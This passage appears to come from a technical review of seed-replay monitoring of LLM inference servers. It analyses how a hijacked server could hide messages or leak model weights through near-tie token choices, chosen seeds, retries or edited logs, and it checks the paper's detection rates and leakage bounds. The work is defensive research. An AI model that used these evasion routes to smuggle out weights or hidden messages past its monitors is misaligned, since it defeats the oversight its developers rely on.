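| Mean surprisal, right seed | 0.50–0.51 | 0.37–0.38 | 0.27 |
| Mean surprisal, wrong seed | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Mean Token-DiFR, right seed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.06 |
| Mean Token-DiFR, wrong seed | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Matching tokens, right seed | 99% | 99% | 95–99.9% |
| Matching tokens, wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Average surprisal is the same with either seed, so it cannot detect the substitution. Karvonen and colleagues found that their surprisal classifiers did slightly better than chance at telling seeds apart, but they attribute this to small differences between the machines in the honest pool. The substitution does raise the Token-DiFR score, from nearly zero to the model's mean surprisal, as calculated above.

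On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models, Token-DiFR's AUC for detecting the wrong seed was 0.67 with 10 tokens, 0.87 with 30, 0.998 with 100 and 1.000 with 300, counting only thresholds with at most 1 percent false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues say that detecting large deviations of this kind takes 100 to 500 tokens. The tokens were shuffled, so a single answer of the same length could be harder to judge.

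They also say that more than 98 percent of tokens match when the seeds agree. That is true of the two 8-billion-parameter models but not of every honest setup of the larger model, which matched 97 percent of tokens on A100 GPUs and 95 percent with HuggingFace's software. Many positions have only one plausible token, so the match rate is also high with the wrong seed, and a monitor that checked only a server's match rate could easily mistake 85 percent for a good result.

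A short message leaves fewer mismatches. At the 0.66 bits per token that Pang and Bai's scheme achieved with Llama 3, a 32-bit secret takes about 50 tokens. If an honest 500-token answer has a 1 percent mismatch rate, it contains about 5 mismatches. If 50 of its tokens carry a message and mismatch 24 percent of the time, it contains about 16. Assuming mismatches are independent, about one honest answer in 14,000 would have 16 or more. Finding that many is good evidence about a single answer, but a service that produces a million answers a day would still get about 70 false alarms a day if it flagged every answer with 16 or more mismatches.

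To test seeded sampling on a commercial service, Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. They merged the answers into a tree that branches wherever two answers with the same beginning diverge. About 95 percent of the points in the tree had a single continuation, compared with 99.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine. These figures probably overstate how predictable the models are, because a beginning that only one answer reached cannot branch. The gap still suggests that a busy service is noisier than a controlled test.

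### Stealing weights through a hijacked server

A sender who knows about the replay will avoid clearly wrong tokens and use only near ties, where the monitor has to tolerate either choice. Rinberg and colleagues calculate how much information these choices can carry. Their attacker controls the inference server and can rewrite its answers. An outside accomplice sends prompts, receives the answers and tries to reconstruct the model's weights. In the formal version, a random string of bits stands in for the weights, and the accomplice must recover the whole string.

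The attacker cannot use other channels, such as the timing of answers, and every answer must correspond to a logged request. The monitor's server is honest and selects answers to check in a way the attacker cannot predict.

At each position, the monitor finds the admissible set $A_t$ of all tokens whose fixed-seed likelihood is above a threshold. An attacker who stays within this set can send at most $\log_2|A_t|$ bits at that position. In the inverse-transform example with $u = 0.745$ and a threshold of 10 percent, *coffee* and *milk* are both admissible, so the limit is 1 bit. If $u$ were 0.3, only *tea* would be admissible and the limit would be zero. If 2 percent of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, a 500-token answer can carry about 10 bits.

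Some honest tokens fall below the threshold. In the Qwen3-30B-A3B experiments, about 0.1 percent of correctly sampled tokens got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second check, based on the token's rank in the reference's logits before the cut-off. They label a token suspicious if it fails the likelihood threshold but ranks among the top eight, and count it as 3 bits of possible leakage. They label a token dangerous if it fails both checks, and count it as the full $\log_2$ of the vocabulary size, or about 16 bits.

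The researchers tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, monitoring limited leakage to less than 0.5 percent of what an attacker could otherwise send. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Results were slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

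**The false-alarm rate**

The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate as below $10^{-2}$, or 1 percent, while its list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$ percent, or one token in 10,000. Only the second fits the reported leakage, because each false alarm, an honest token that the monitor classes as dangerous, counts as a complete leak of that token. If 1 percent of honest tokens were classed as dangerous, they alone would contribute 1 percent to the leakage, twice the reported total.

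At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 tokens, the experiment's roughly 250,000 tokens would contain only about 25 false alarms, so the estimate of that rate is based on little data. About 5 percent of honest 500-token answers would also contain at least one token wrongly flagged as dangerous. A monitor that blocked an answer for a single flagged token would interrupt many ordinary users, so counting flagged tokens per user or server would work better.

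**What the 0.5 percent limit allows**

The 200-fold slowdown is relative to an attacker who can send any token, including gibberish, at 16 bits each. Seed replay cuts that to half a percent, or at most 0.08 bits per token. An attacker who already has to pass token-likelihood tests can send no more than the text's entropy, which this model's mean surprisal of 0.27 nats suggests is about 0.39 bits per token. For that attacker, seed replay cuts the rate by a factor of about five. The factor may be larger in practice, since 0.08 bits is an upper limit and taking the second choice at every near tie would raise the average score.

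The limit also leaves out the attacker's choice of where to put the flagged tokens. Honest text contains some, so a few more or fewer in any one place will not raise an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues considered settings in which up to 0.5 percent of tokens were flagged. At that rate, the choice of positions could carry up to 0.045 bits per token, which raises the total to about 0.13 bits.

Sending the weights of the earlier 8-billion-parameter model would take about a trillion tokens at 0.13 bits per token, compared with 195 billion for a distribution-preserving message at 0.66 bits per token. But even at the lower rate, a 500-token answer could carry about 60 bits, enough for a password.

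**Choosing prompts with many near ties**

All of these measurements come from ordinary prompts. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain by finding prompts where the sampler's choice is often close. For Gumbel-max sampling at temperature 1, the probabilities themselves set a limit. A token with probability $p_i$ wins by more than a margin $\delta$ if it would still win after losing $\delta$ from its logit. The chance of that is

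$$\frac{p_i e^{-\delta}}{p_i e^{-\delta} + 1 - p_i} \ge p_i e^{-\delta}$$

Summed over all tokens, the chance that some token wins by more than $\delta$ is at least $e^{-\delta}$. Near ties therefore occur at no more than $1-e^{-\delta}$ of positions on average, which is less than $\delta$. If the monitor treats margins below 0.05 as possible rounding errors, no prompt can produce near ties at more than about 5 percent of positions on average. In the breakfast example, the figure is 3.2 percent.

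For a small margin, the rate of near ties is about $\delta$ times the chance that two independent draws differ. That chance is 24 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, according to the wrong-seed results. The worst prompt would therefore produce about four times as many near ties as ordinary text for Llama and about seven times as many for Qwen. This assumes that the prompt does not increase the numerical noise and that the attacker cannot choose the seed. The limit also depends on the temperature $T$, because $\delta$ becomes $\delta/T$, so the accomplice should not be able to set $T$ very low.

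Rinberg and colleagues suggest reducing the ambiguity by having the server settle near ties with a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This may not help much, because the server's and monitor's calculations would sometimes differ on whether a margin was small enough for the rule to apply, and margins close to that cutoff are about as common as margins close to zero.

### Checking the printed bounds

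The paper also proves three theorems about how much an attacker can leak. Theorem 5.1 covers the case where the accomplice knows the seed. If at most $2^{\ell\tau}$ texts of length $\ell$ pass the monitor's check, the accomplice's chance of recovering an $n$-bit secret is at most $2^{\ell\tau-n}$. This part is sound, since the number of different texts an accomplice can receive limits the number of different secrets it can recover. With 500 tokens and $\tau$ at 0.08 bits per token, the chance of recovering a 60-bit secret is at most one in a million.

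The theorem's other half is of no practical use. For a vocabulary $\mathcal{T}$, it limits the false-alarm rate to

$$\alpha \le |\mathcal{T}|^{\ell}\, 2^{-\ell\tau}$$

With a 16-bit vocabulary, 500 tokens and a threshold of 1 bit per token, the right-hand side is $2^{7500}$, which places no useful limit on the false-alarm rate because a rate can't exceed 1. The formula drops below 1 only when $\tau$ is above 16 bits, and the leakage limit is then as large as the whole vocabulary allows. So a monitor has to measure its false-alarm rate on honest traffic.

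Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 cover an accomplice who does not know the seed. They use a simplified model in which each position allows $q$ tokens with probability $p$ and only one token otherwise. Rinberg and colleagues suggest $p = 0.02$ and $q = 2$ as a rough match for their experiments. Theorem 5.2 makes the stronger assumptions, because the attacker must commit to each token before learning the random number for the next one. It should therefore give the lower limit. With these values, its formula gives

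$$\log_2 2 - h(0.98) - 0.98\log_2 1 \approx 0.86 \text{ bits per token}$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. Theorem 5.3 gives about 0.02 bits, more than 40 times less.

The formula in Theorem 5.2 appears to be mistaken in treating every token forced by the seed as the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attacker cannot choose a forced token, so with two candidates it matches the message half of the time by chance. A token that is wrong 98 percent of the time would be very informative, because the accomplice could invert it. If forced tokens are random, 49 percent of all tokens disagree with the message, and the limit becomes $1 - h(0.49)$, or about 0.0003 bits per token. Theorem 5.2 would then be by far the strongest of the three, as its assumptions suggest it should be.

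Theorem 5.3 is more believable, but the figure of 0.02 bits applies only to very long texts. The formula is $(p+\delta)\log_2 q$, where $\delta$ allows for an attacker who tries several continuations and keeps the one with the most near ties. For a 500-token answer and 500 tries, the proof requires $\delta$ to be about 0.04 to keep the chance of exceeding the limit below 0.1 percent. The limit for a single answer is then 0.06 bits per token.

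Both flawed formulas were still in the paper as of March 2026. Readers should check for a correction before relying on the theorems. The admissible-set measurements do not depend on either formula.

### Who chooses the seed

Replay checks only that the tokens follow from the seed, so the attacker must not choose the seed. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chosen seed can carry up to 32 bits, which a receiver can recover from the text. Every token would pass the replay, because the sampler used the recorded seed.

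The monitor or a neutral party should therefore generate the seed and attach it to the request before the server starts writing. Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about who may set the seed. Their main threat model lets outside users set it, but the guarantees depend on the stricter rule in their appendix on trust assumptions, which says that an attacker must not be able to choose or influence the seed.

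The server must also be unable to restart with new seeds and choose which answer to send, because that choice carries information without causing a mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues call for limiting retries and recording each one.

The seed also needs to be long, because an attacker could search every value of a short one in advance. Rinberg and colleagues recommend combining the seed with a secret key through a cryptographic hash function. In the most cautious design, the key stays on a trusted machine, which releases the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous token. The two machines must communicate frequently, but the cryptography takes little computation compared with running the model.

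### What the log has to contain

The log must hold the seed and the versions of the model and the serving code, in addition to what a logit comparison needs. It must also record the output that was actually sent. Otherwise, a hijacked server could send one answer to an accomplice and log the answer that the seed would have produced, and replay would not detect the switch. In Rinberg and colleagues' design, a separate gateway between the server and the users keeps the log.

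The attacker must not be able to edit the log afterward either. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing a cryptographic hash of each record in a structure that reveals any later change, and signing with a key that only the logging device holds. Other systems can keep copies of the hashes they have seen and periodically check that the log still contains them.

The monitor can replay a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1 percent of answers carry hidden messages, checking about 460 gives a 99 percent chance of including at least one, and checking 12,460 gives the same chance of including at least 100. These numbers do not grow with total traffic, so a large service can check a small share of its answers. But the calculation assumes that messages are spread randomly through the traffic, and samples of this size would almost certainly miss a single leaked password in a million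 answers.

### Which weights to replay

Replaying the seed with the suspect model's own weights misses a message that the model itself hides, so the monitor has to use the reference model's logits. Suppose the suspect put all its probability on *milk*. With the noise in the Gumbel-max table, the reference would still have returned *coffee*, and *milk* gets a score of 2.19.

This works well only if the reference is a copy of the weights that the suspect is supposed to be running. Suppose the monitor has only an earlier version, and harmless training has since raised the model's probability of *tea* to 97 percent. With the same noise, the two versions would choose different drinks about 47 percent of the time. A model that hid messages while keeping all four drinks in their original proportions would differ from the reference 66 percent of the time. Both rates are far higher than numerical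 noise could cause, so the monitor could not tell from a high mismatch rate alone which kind of model it had.
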